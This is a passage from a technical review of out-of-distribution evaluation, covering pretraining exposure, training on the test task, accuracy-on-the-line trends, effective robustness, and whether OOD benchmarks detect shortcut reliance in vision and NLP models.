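With invented words, accuracy was no lower in new roles than in familiar ones, which suggests that most of the loss came from the unfamiliar words and not from difficulty in recombining them. The new tokens did produce a large gap, but it is hard to interpret because extensive pretraining may make it harder for a model to use tokens added later, which is a different problem from prior exposure to the words. In the same setting, the smaller T5-small scored 27.9% on the whole OOD test after full pretraining and 74.9% with no pretraining.

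*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the comparison to other models. Replacing the words with invented ones sharply lowered the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining. Invented words are therefore not harder for every model, and the original split overstates only the pretrained models' ability.

But exposure doesn't explain all of the benefit of pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on program code, also significantly improved results on COGS, though such corpora would give a model little practice with English sentences about hedgehogs. Pretraining also hasn't made all of COGS easy. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, by Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, describes one COGS task on which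 models generally succeed and another on which no present-day model makes any progress.

### Practice in the test task

Developers increasingly add questions with answers, instructions and other task-like material to the pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how this affects two benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. They compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such practices, by fitting

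A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy, C is the computation used for pretraining, c_e is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. The last term is random error.

The advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, which included about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the difference was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

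The newer models' original advantage probably did not come from memorized answers. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, newer models had no significant advantage under the standard method, which scores the probability of each answer's text. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to the probability method reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. If the newer models had memorized the answers, changing the format should have mattered much less.

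In OOD tests, differences in earlier training on the task are mainly a problem with prompted models, where they can be large. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned all 19 models in their survey on the same source data, which evens out much of this difference but doesn't even out familiarity with the domain. A model that has already trained on captions will have an advantage on SNLI even if every model has learned inference from MNLI.

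### Model size and the amount of fine-tuning

Larger models and longer training both reduce some failures. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) found in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* that larger models relied much less on word overlap in inference, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. Smaller models also relied on it less with longer training. The evidence suggested that the advantage of size came from pretraining.

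Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models on 32, 64 or 128 examples, so their results show how a gap develops as a model learns the source dataset. Each cell gives accuracy on SNLI, then on MNLI, with the gap in brackets.

| Model trained on SNLI | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 65.2, 58.3 (6.9) | 87.5, 71.8 (15.7) | 94.2, 78.6 (15.6) |
| OPT-30B | 75.8, 62.5 (13.3) | 94.5, 78.8 (15.7) | 96.1, 86.0 (10.1) |
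| OLMo2-7B | 56.7, 53.6 (3.1) | 70.3, 56.3 (14.0) | 90.6, 70.7 (19.9) |
| OLMo2-32B | 67.7, 59.0 (8.7) | 92.7, 72.1 (20.6) | 98.0, 84.1 (13.9) |

With 32 examples, OLMo2-7B had a gap of only 3.1 points because it was barely better than guessing on either dataset. The gaps widened as the models learned SNLI, then narrowed at 128 examples for the two largest models. Larger models generally had smaller gaps at that point, but OLMo2-13B, which isn't in the table, scored ten points lower on SNLI than OLMo2-7B. MNLI accuracy often varied by several points between training runs, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain.

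Full fine-tuning gave a much smaller gap from SNLI to MNLI in the survey by Gupta and colleagues. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | OLMo2-32B | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 128 SNLI pairs | SNLI's full training set, three passes |
| Labels | Two, without "neutral" | Three |
| Accuracy of guessing | 50% | About 33% |
| SNLI (ID) | 98.0% | 92.16% |
| MNLI, matched for T5-3B (OOD) | 84.1% | 88.86% |
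| Gap | 13.9 | 3.30 |

OLMo2-32B was also fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and it answered a yes-or-no question about each pair. T5-3B was more accurate on MNLI even though it had to choose among three labels and had about a tenth as many parameters. Its larger amount of training data is therefore a plausible reason for T5-3B's smaller gap. But the models also differed in pretraining data and fine-tuning method, so the comparison can't show how much the extra examples contributed. A direct test would fine-tune the same model on both amounts of data, with the same labels and method.

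More fine-tuning can also make OOD results worse. Teterwak and colleagues' CLIP model averaged 71.5% on DomainBed's target domains before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the source domains lowered this to 65.5%, while CLIPood raised it to 78.1%. The stopping point can matter too. In the study of OPT and OLMo2, OPT-30B's OOD accuracy rose and fell during a single fine-tuning run, while OLMo2-32B's was fairly stable.

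### What researchers can check

When the pretraining data are public, researchers can search them for test items. An exact search works well for invented words, because a string that never occurs in C4 can't have been in T5's pretraining on C4. It works less well for ordinary sentences, because it misses reworded copies. Searching for similar images or texts finds more matches, and a domain classifier can estimate how much of the pretraining data resembles the test data.

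A classifier needs a domain that people can define and label, which is easier for sketches than for the style of a hospital's records. Even then, it shows only that the model had the opportunity to learn from such data. To measure the effect of that data, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to train about 28 new models, which took around 8,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips. Searches can also be difficult, even when the training data are public. Boglioni and colleagues found it harder than expected to search OLMo2's training data for their test sets, because most tools depend on enormous indexes.

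When a model's training data is closed, researchers can try membership tests, which look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has trained on a particular text. One method, Min-K%++, checks whether even the least predictable words in a text have unusually high probability under the model. Another, Time Travel in LLMs, gives the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. Boglioni and colleagues tried both on OPT and OLMo2, and most results were inconclusive. They judged that the models had not memorized whole test sets, since this would have made the tests trivial. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also doubt such methods, saying they have partial success at best.

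Another check is to compare dates, since a model can't have trained on a test item written after its training data ends. This doesn't help with SNLI (2015) or MNLI (2017), which are older than the pretrained models in these studies. It also rules out only copies, because the model may have trained on millions of captions similar to a new one. Newer items may also be harder or easier than older ones, so a difference in accuracy doesn't prove that the model had memorized the older ones.

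Models can also be grouped by date, as in the comparison before and after November 2023. Moving that date by a few months didn't change the findings. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the date alone couldn't have shown that task practice was responsible. The evidence for that came from fine-tuning every model on the same data and changing the question format.

Researchers can also change test items in ways that shouldn't affect accuracy. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) varied a simple common-sense mathematics problem without changing its structure or difficulty. Accuracy fluctuated strongly, even for the early reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek R1, and many models with high benchmark scores got almost none of the variants right. Leaked test items could explain the high scores, as Nezhurina et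 al. suggest, but a model could also be sensitive to small changes without having trained on the benchmark.

### Is broad coverage a flaw or a gain?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of OOD generalization. CLIP does well on sketches because it has trained on sketches. When the team removed sketches from the training data, its accuracy on renditions fell to about that of ImageNet-trained models. On this view, the rendition tests no longer measure what their designers intended, and researchers who rely on them will overestimate how well a model handles new kinds of images.

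One argument for accepting broad coverage is that it serves users. Someone who wants to sort drawings is better off with the CLIP model trained on a random web sample, which correctly classifies more than twice as many renditions as the one trained only on natural images. It doesn't matter to this user whether the model generalized from photographs or learned from other drawings. Adding varied data is also one of the most reliable ways to make a model work in more settings, so it would be odd to count that data against the model.

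Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every language model the same preparation for the test task before comparing them, because nobody can reliably detect or prevent such practice. They defend this by comparing it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and it became common. Equal preparation makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't show how any of them would handle a task or domain for which nobody prepared them.

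Whether pretraining coverage of a test domain counts as robustness depends on the inputs the model will receive in use. Good results on a familiar domain are relevant evidence if those inputs resemble the pretraining data, but they provide little evidence if the inputs come from a specialized source, such as a new scientific instrument. DomainBed contains examples of both cases. On all of PACS, CLIPood came within 0.4 points of the model that had trained on the target domain, but on TerraIncognita's wildlife photographs it was 33.9 points behind the equivalent model.

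## What do results from many models reveal about a split?

Testing many models on the same split shows how OOD accuracy changes as ID accuracy improves, which a single model's gap can't show. On many splits, the two rise together so regularly that one predicts the other. This pattern helps distinguish a more robust model from one that is merely more accurate. Some researchers also take it as a sign that popular benchmarks don't test reliance on shortcuts.

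### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each split, they trained a varied set of models on the source data and plotted each model as a point, with its ID test accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD test accuracy on the vertical axis. On most of their splits, the points lay close to a rising straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

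Both axes use a transformed scale, the probit:

z = Φ⁻¹(accuracy),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transformation stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point of accuracy removes a larger share of the remaining errors. Without it, a straight line could hold only over a limited range, because accuracy cannot go above 100%. Miller and colleagues found that the lines were much more precise on the probit scale.

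The fit, R², is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy perfectly.

| Training data → test data | Shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2 | Repetition of the original collection procedure | 0.997 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | Repetition of the original collection procedure | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 | Images from another source | 0.991 |
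| FMoW | Later satellite images, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 with random noise | Artificial noise | 0.44 |

A split with a close fit can still have a large gap. ImageNetV2 has one of the best fits in the table, but models lost more than ten points on it. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more of the source data mostly moved it along the line rather than above it.

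The slope gives the rise in transformed OOD accuracy for each unit of transformed ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which the inputs form two noisy clusters, one for each label. The shift multiplies the distance between the clusters by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the clusters in a random direction. For linear classifiers with many input features,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

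A slope below 1 then means that the classes are harder to tell apart in the OOD test. The random movement has hardly any effect, because in a space with many dimensions it is very unlikely to align with the direction a classifier relies on. If someone chose the movement to exploit what the models had learned, the models' results might no longer fall on a line.

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, values that Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, the formula gives these results:

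| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 |

As accuracy on the source data rises, the gap widens and then narrows, although the shift stays the same and every model is on the same line. A model can therefore come within a three-point margin just by becoming more accurate on the source data.

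Some shifts produce no useful linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, reduced it.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the line to separate robustness from accuracy. They define a model's effective robustness as

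ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. They fit the trend to models trained without any special technique for robustness.

Their example compares a model that scores 80% on the ID test and 75% on the OOD test with one that scores 90% and 76%. The second model has higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with five for the first. If the trend is the line with slope 0.7 from the table above, the predicted OOD accuracy is 72.2% for the first model and 81.5% for the second, so their effective robustness is +2.8 and −5.5 points.

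A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse, by lowering ID accuracy a lot and OOD accuracy somewhat less. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the technique causes:

τ = acc_OOD(with the technique) − acc_OOD(without it).

Their results on video frames show why both measures are needed. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video test. But it lowered the OOD accuracy of ResNet-50 models, a common design, by an average of 8.5 points on the same test, so the ordinary model would have been a better choice for classifying those frames.

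Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, though unevenly. One model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another that used the same collection did 0.23 points worse than expected.

The three MNLI to SNLI results from 2017, 2021 and 2023 allow a rough calculation of the same kind. On the probit scale, a line through ESIM (72.3% on MNLI, 60.7% on SNLI) and RoBERTa-base (84.8% and 80.4%) predicts about 90.5% on SNLI for a model with T5-11B's MNLI accuracy. T5-11B scored 90.16%, so its small gap is about what its higher MNLI accuracy predicts, with no extra robustness. The baseline is poor, though, because it uses only two models from different studies, one of which had no pretraining. A proper estimate would need many models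 with similar training data.

On some OOD tests, the trend bends. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Fitting one straight line to all the models would give misleading values of ρ, so Taori and colleagues fitted a separate line on each side of the bend.

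### Comparing models with different pretraining data

Comparing models by effective robustness means assuming that the ID test measures each model's performance on familiar data. The ImageNet test does this for models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on captioned web images. ImageNet may be a shift for CLIP too, so CLIP's ImageNet score can understate its performance on familiar data. The trend then predicts too low an OOD score for CLIP, which makes CLIP appear unusually robust.

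*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) proposes controlling for accuracy on several ID tests that together cover the training data of all the models being compared. CLIP-like models had shown surprisingly large gains in effective robustness when ImageNet was the only ID test, but the gains were smaller under the new measure. This fits the later finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that CLIP does far worse on sketches and paintings when trained without them. However, the correction requires knowing what each model was trained on, which outsiders usually don't know for closed models.

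Pretraining moves models off the line on some datasets but not others. Miller and colleagues pretrained models on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on each dataset. On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, these models did better on both tests than models trained from scratch but stayed on the same line. On iWildCam, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may help with new wildlife cameras in iWildCam but not with FMoW's satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

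ImageNet classifiers applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning departed from the usual line, and their accuracy on the original and newly collected images was closer to equal. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself. The models still scored lower on the new images, which suggests that those images are also harder for current methods.

### When a line counts against a benchmark

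Many researchers build OOD benchmarks to find training methods that make models ignore shortcuts. But *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on the seven datasets of DomainBed and found that ordinary training, when done carefully, did as well as the best of them. The special methods may not work, or the benchmarks may not penalize the shortcuts that those methods remove.

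Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* A shortcut raises accuracy on data where it predicts the label. If the shortcut is misleading on the OOD test, models that use it more should score higher on the ID test and lower on the OOD test, which would pull the points away from a rising line. A strong rising line therefore suggests that the test contains no harmful change in a shortcut, and Salaudeen and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts.

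Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The model instead learned to detect the tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. Testing it on untreated patients would expose this, because they have the condition but no tube. Testing it on X-rays from another hospital wouldn't expose the problem if patients there had tubes just as often.

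Salaudeen and colleagues show that a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut only if it changes the shortcut's relation to the label in a way that harms OOD accuracy. Weakening the shortcut may not be enough. For instance, in an invented task, one genuine feature and one shortcut are equally informative in the training data and have independent noise. One model uses only the genuine feature, and the other gives both equal weight.

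| Strength of the shortcut in the OOD test | Genuine feature only | Both features | Gap for the model using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shift) | 84.1% | 92.1% | 0 |
| 60% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 84.1% | 80.2% | 11.9 |
| −50% (reversed) | 84.1% | 63.8% | 28.3 |

When the shortcut keeps 60% of its strength, the model that uses it has a five-point gap but is still the more accurate of the two on the OOD test, so a method that removed the shortcut would look like a failure. In this example, ignoring the shortcut becomes the better choice once it falls below about 41% of its original strength, so it needn't reverse completely. The threshold would differ with other features or weights.

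### Which benchmarks pass

Whether ColoredMNIST tests for a colour shortcut depends on which domain is the OOD test. The dataset consists of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour usually predicts the label. In one common version, the relation between colour and label has a strength of +90% in one domain, +80% in a second and −90% in a third, where it is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the usual training methods do badly on the −90% domain but well on the other two.

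A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how large the reversal can be. Shape determined the label, and colour matched the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% of the time in the OOD test. A model trained in the ordinary way reached about 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the OOD test, while a model that used only shape scored near 85% on both. If OOD accuracy were plotted against training accuracy, the line through the two models would slope steeply downwards.

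Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. A follow-up paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across large sets of models. It was 0.89 on TerraIncognita's wildlife photographs, 0.86 on chest X-rays from a new source and 0.81 on PACS with sketches as the OOD test. All three full OOD sets therefore fail the screen, even though CLIPood lost more accuracy to the shift on TerraIncognita than on any other DomainBed dataset.

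Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new benchmarks. Such an event can break a relationship that held in every earlier dataset, whereas a move to another hospital or camera may not.

### What a line cannot prove

Whether a split shows accuracy on the line depends partly on how strong a correlation is required. The follow-up study counts any correlation above 0.3, an R² of only 0.09. By that standard, it found a positive trend on the full OOD sets of Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no precise one, though the two studies also used different models. When the correlation is this weak, some models can still rely on a shortcut and fail.

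It also depends on which models are in the plot. If they all use the shortcut to a similar degree and differ mainly in how well they have learned the rest of the task, ID and OOD accuracy can rise together even though the shortcut does harm. Results on ColoredMNIST in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggest how this might happen:

| Training examples | Ordinary training, OOD accuracy | Training on grey images, OOD accuracy | Difference |
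|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 82.0% | 13.0 |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 93.0% | 3.0 |

With ordinary training, more data raised OOD accuracy by 21 points. If ID accuracy also rose, as it normally does with more data, these two models would lie on a rising line. But colour lowered OOD accuracy at both dataset sizes, compared with grey images. It is safer to draw conclusions from such a line when the plot includes models designed to avoid the shortcut.

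Researchers tend to leave such models out. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (2022) warns that when the two kinds of accuracy conflict, studies that select models by ID accuracy will miss the ones with the best OOD performance. Their plots may then show OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy because the researchers discarded the exceptions. The follow-up study found that a trend across a whole test set can also hide subsets on which more accurate models do worse.

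Conversely, the lack of a linear trend doesn't prove that a shortcut has changed. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. The R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images. The poor fit apparently came from the structure of the noise, which is unrelated to any shortcut for the label. They suspected that the variation on Camelyon17 arose partly because many images come from the same slide or hospital and resemble one another.

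Calling a split "misspecified" also judges it for only one purpose. Models' accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 fall almost perfectly on a line, so ImageNetV2 is a poor choice for comparing methods that remove shortcuts. It is still useful for measuring how accuracy changes when the photographs are less clear.

### Three requirements for a shortcut benchmark

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) approaches the same problem by comparing training methods. The benchmarks in the study divide the test data into groups by label and by an attribute that a model may use as a shortcut. In Waterbirds, the label is whether a bird lives on land or water and the attribute is the background, so waterbirds on land backgrounds form one group. The usual score is accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

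They began with a disagreement. In published results, the best method on Waterbirds, called DFR, was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, plants and animals in different settings. Averaging the scores would hide the conflict, so they set three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. Ordinary training should fail on some groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
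2. The benchmark should tell methods apart. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with benchmarks that pose a different problem.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train two copies of a model, one in the ordinary way and one with extra weight on rare combinations of attribute and label. Each training example gets the weight

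w = N / N(a, y),

where N is the number of training examples and N(a, y) is the number with the same attribute a and label y. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

K = log [ P(Y_worst | X_worst, reweighted model) / P(Y_worst | X_worst, ordinary model) ].

If the reweighted model assigns a probability of 0.8 to an image's correct label and the ordinary model assigns 0.2, K for that image is log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. A high K means that the shortcut is a large part of what makes the task hard. A K near zero means that discouraging the shortcut makes little difference, and a negative K means that discouraging it makes the worst group harder to classify.

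K depends on the model as well as the data. A strong link between colour and label is harmless to a model that receives only grey images, but a statistic calculated from the dataset alone would not reflect this. Bell and colleagues checked K on altered versions of Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also made Citybirds, a copy with urban and rural backgrounds, which had the same K as Waterbirds, 1.32.

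| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agrees with similar benchmarks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | Yes |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | No |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | No |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | 5.8 (published results) | Yes |

Bell and colleagues calculated how much the correlation between two benchmarks' scores fell as the difference between their K values grew. It fell by 0.41 per unit of difference for Waterbirds but hardly changed for ImageNetBG and MultiNLI.

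ImageNetBG sorts photographs into nine broad classes, with the background as the intended shortcut. Models trained the ordinary way did about equally well on every group, so there was no failing group for a better method to improve. But this version has no background labels and its groups are just the classes, so the similar scores don't show that models ignored the background.

In MultiNLI (also called MNLI), the attribute is whether a sentence pair contains negation words. Accuracy differed widely between groups, yet K was slightly negative, so the negation shortcut doesn't seem to be BERT's main difficulty on the worst group. MultiNLI's failure on agreement is less convincing because most of the other benchmarks contain images, and Bell and colleagues say that a K calculated with BERT cannot be compared with one from an image model. They also stress that the fault is in using MultiNLI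 for a purpose its makers did not intend.

The screening has had modest practical value so far. For each of eight datasets, Bell and colleagues picked the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. Compared with picking the method with the best average over all benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy on six datasets and lowered it on two, for an average gain of about a third of a point. They give no numerical cutoffs for the three requirements, so borderline cases require judgement. MetaShift, a set of indoor and outdoor photographs of cats and dogs, counts as valid with a spread across methods of 2.95, not far above ImageNetBG's 2.16.

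### A large gap that doesn't test shortcuts

NICO++ meets the requirements, but it measures something different from Waterbirds. The best method reached only 37.78% on its worst group, so the benchmark is difficult, but with a K of −0.47, the labelled shortcut doesn't explain the difficulty. A likely reason is that the dataset had the largest change in inputs and the smallest change in the relation between inputs and labels of the nine benchmarks compared in *NICO++* (2023), the paper that introduced it. *OoD Bench* (2022) makes a similar distinction between diversity shift, where the test contains new kinds of input, and correlation shift, where a feature such as colour comes to predict a different label.

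The 90% and three-point rule can show that a strong model still loses accuracy on a split, but not whether the loss comes from unfamiliar scenes, unclear photographs or a misleading shortcut. A researcher who kept a split because of its large gap and then used it to compare methods for removing shortcuts could reject a method that works. In the invented example with the shortcut at 60% strength, removing the shortcut closes a five-point gap but lowers OOD accuracy by three points.

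A small gap for one model doesn't disqualify a shortcut test either. The best model in the 2023 survey solved nearly all of the lexical-overlap part of HANS. But on a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned would form an almost vertical strip, so the test still separates BERT models with nearly the same ID accuracy.

K can change with the model in the same way. Bell and colleagues calculated it with ResNet-50 and BERT. A model with broader pretraining might learn the genuine features in Waterbirds more easily and rely less on the background, which would lower K for that model even though the images are the same. Anyone using the screen for a newer model should therefore retrain that model both ways and recalculate K.

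## Can a model pass an OOD test and still rely on shortcuts?

Yes, it can. In the survey by Gupta and colleagues, the T5-11B model that transferred well from MNLI to SNLI still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong in two parts of HANS. It handled the change from phone calls and government documents to photo captions, but still made word-overlap mistakes that people rarely make.

A model that relies on a shortcut can still score well on an OOD test in two ways. The training and test datasets may share the shortcut, so it works on both. Or the shortcut may fail on only part of the test set, so the average score stays high despite the errors there.

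### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

The most direct evidence on shared shortcuts comes from extractive question answering, the task in SQuAD, where a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. The model can often find the answer without understanding the question, for example by choosing a phrase near words that also appear in the question.

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice*, measure how much a model depends on such a shortcut by dividing SQuAD's own validation questions:

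1. A program calculates a number for each question, such as how many words separate the correct answer from the nearest question word.
2. A threshold divides the questions into a group where the shortcut works and a group where it doesn't.
3. The model answers 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group. The score is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.
4. The drop is the distance between the two groups' ranges of scores, after removing the most extreme 2.5% at each end. If the ranges overlap, the drop is zero.

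With L and U for the lower and upper ends of each group's range, the drop is

max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁).

This makes the measure conservative, although the researchers also choose the threshold that gives the largest drop, which pushes the other way.

A drop doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because the questions in one group may be harder. Several people answered each SQuAD validation question, so Mikula and colleagues also calculated the drop for people by scoring the annotators' answers against one another.

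| Feature that divides the questions | BERT-base | RoBERTa-Large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Distance from the answer to question words | 8.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Rare words shared by question and answer | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Number of names in the passage that fit the question | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Words shared by question and passage | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

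Distance to question words is a real shortcut for both models, since people hardly do worse when the answer is far from those words. By contrast, when answers are long, people's scores drop at least as much as the models', probably because it is hard to agree on exactly where a long answer begins and ends.

### Do OOD scores find the models that use shortcuts?

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to ten models trained on SQuAD. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other five. The underlying pretrained models range from BERT-base (about 2018) to DeBERTa-v3-Large (about 2021).

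They ranked the models by relative drop in accuracy on each of the five features in the table, then averaged the ranks. They also ranked the models by exact match on SQuAD and on five OOD datasets. If OOD tests expose shortcuts, the models that score best on them should also have the smallest drops.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

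A τ of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they agree on half the pairs, as unrelated rankings would on average. The last column below recalculates τ from the published ranks without the answer-length factor, because people also show the drop associated with answer length.

| Test dataset | τ, all five features | τ, without answer length |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.63 |
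| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The paper gives two values for TriviaQA, 0.87 in a table and 0.81 in a chart. Calculating the value from the ranks gives 0.81, so the table is probably wrong.

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are almost no help in identifying which models depend on these shortcuts, and the ordinary ID test is much better than either. This holds whether or not answer length is included. TriviaQA beats the ID test, 0.81 to 0.70, only when answer length is included, and without it the ID test comes out ahead. Even with answer length included, ten models give only 45 pairs, and the difference comes down to the order of about two of them.

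The ID test also has an advantage here because the measure of shortcut reliance uses the same SQuAD questions. A model that gets nearly all of them right makes few errors that could fall mostly in one group.

The size of the drop from in-distribution to OOD scores doesn't identify the uninformative tests. The model that relied least on shortcuts, an ELECTRA-Large, scored 89.25 on SQuAD. Across the five OOD datasets, its smallest loss was 27 points on NaturalQuestions and its largest was 53 on SearchQA, so a researcher who chose the hardest dataset would have picked SearchQA.

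Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format explains part of this. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions passages contain references within the text, so a model's score may depend mostly on how well it handles these features. They also looked at dataset size and passage length, but they offer the format explanation only as a hypothesis.

Choosing a model by the wrong test led to a modestly worse result. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large. That is about 29% more, although the paper's text gives 23%. Roughly three quarters of the difference comes from answer length, so these figures are weak evidence that T5-Large depends more on real shortcuts.

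### Other datasets with the same shortcuts

Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large separately on each dataset and measured its performance drops on SQuAD's validation questions to find out whether the datasets share shortcuts.

| Training dataset | Average relative drop on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 3.17% |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22% |
| TriviaQA | 15.28% |
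| SearchQA | 16.21% |

Models that had never trained on SQuAD still did worse when SQuAD's shortcuts failed, and two of them did far worse. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the datasets contain the same types of shortcut.

*Think Twice* reports that a model trained on TriviaQA scored 43.2 points lower on one answer-length group than on the other. This gap needs careful interpretation because TriviaQA may simply have trained the model to give short answers. But the model's score also dropped on features other than answer length. The drop for distance to question words was 5.2 points, compared with 4.8 after training on SQuAD, and the drop for words shared with the passage was 4.5 points, compared with 0.4 after training on SQuAD.

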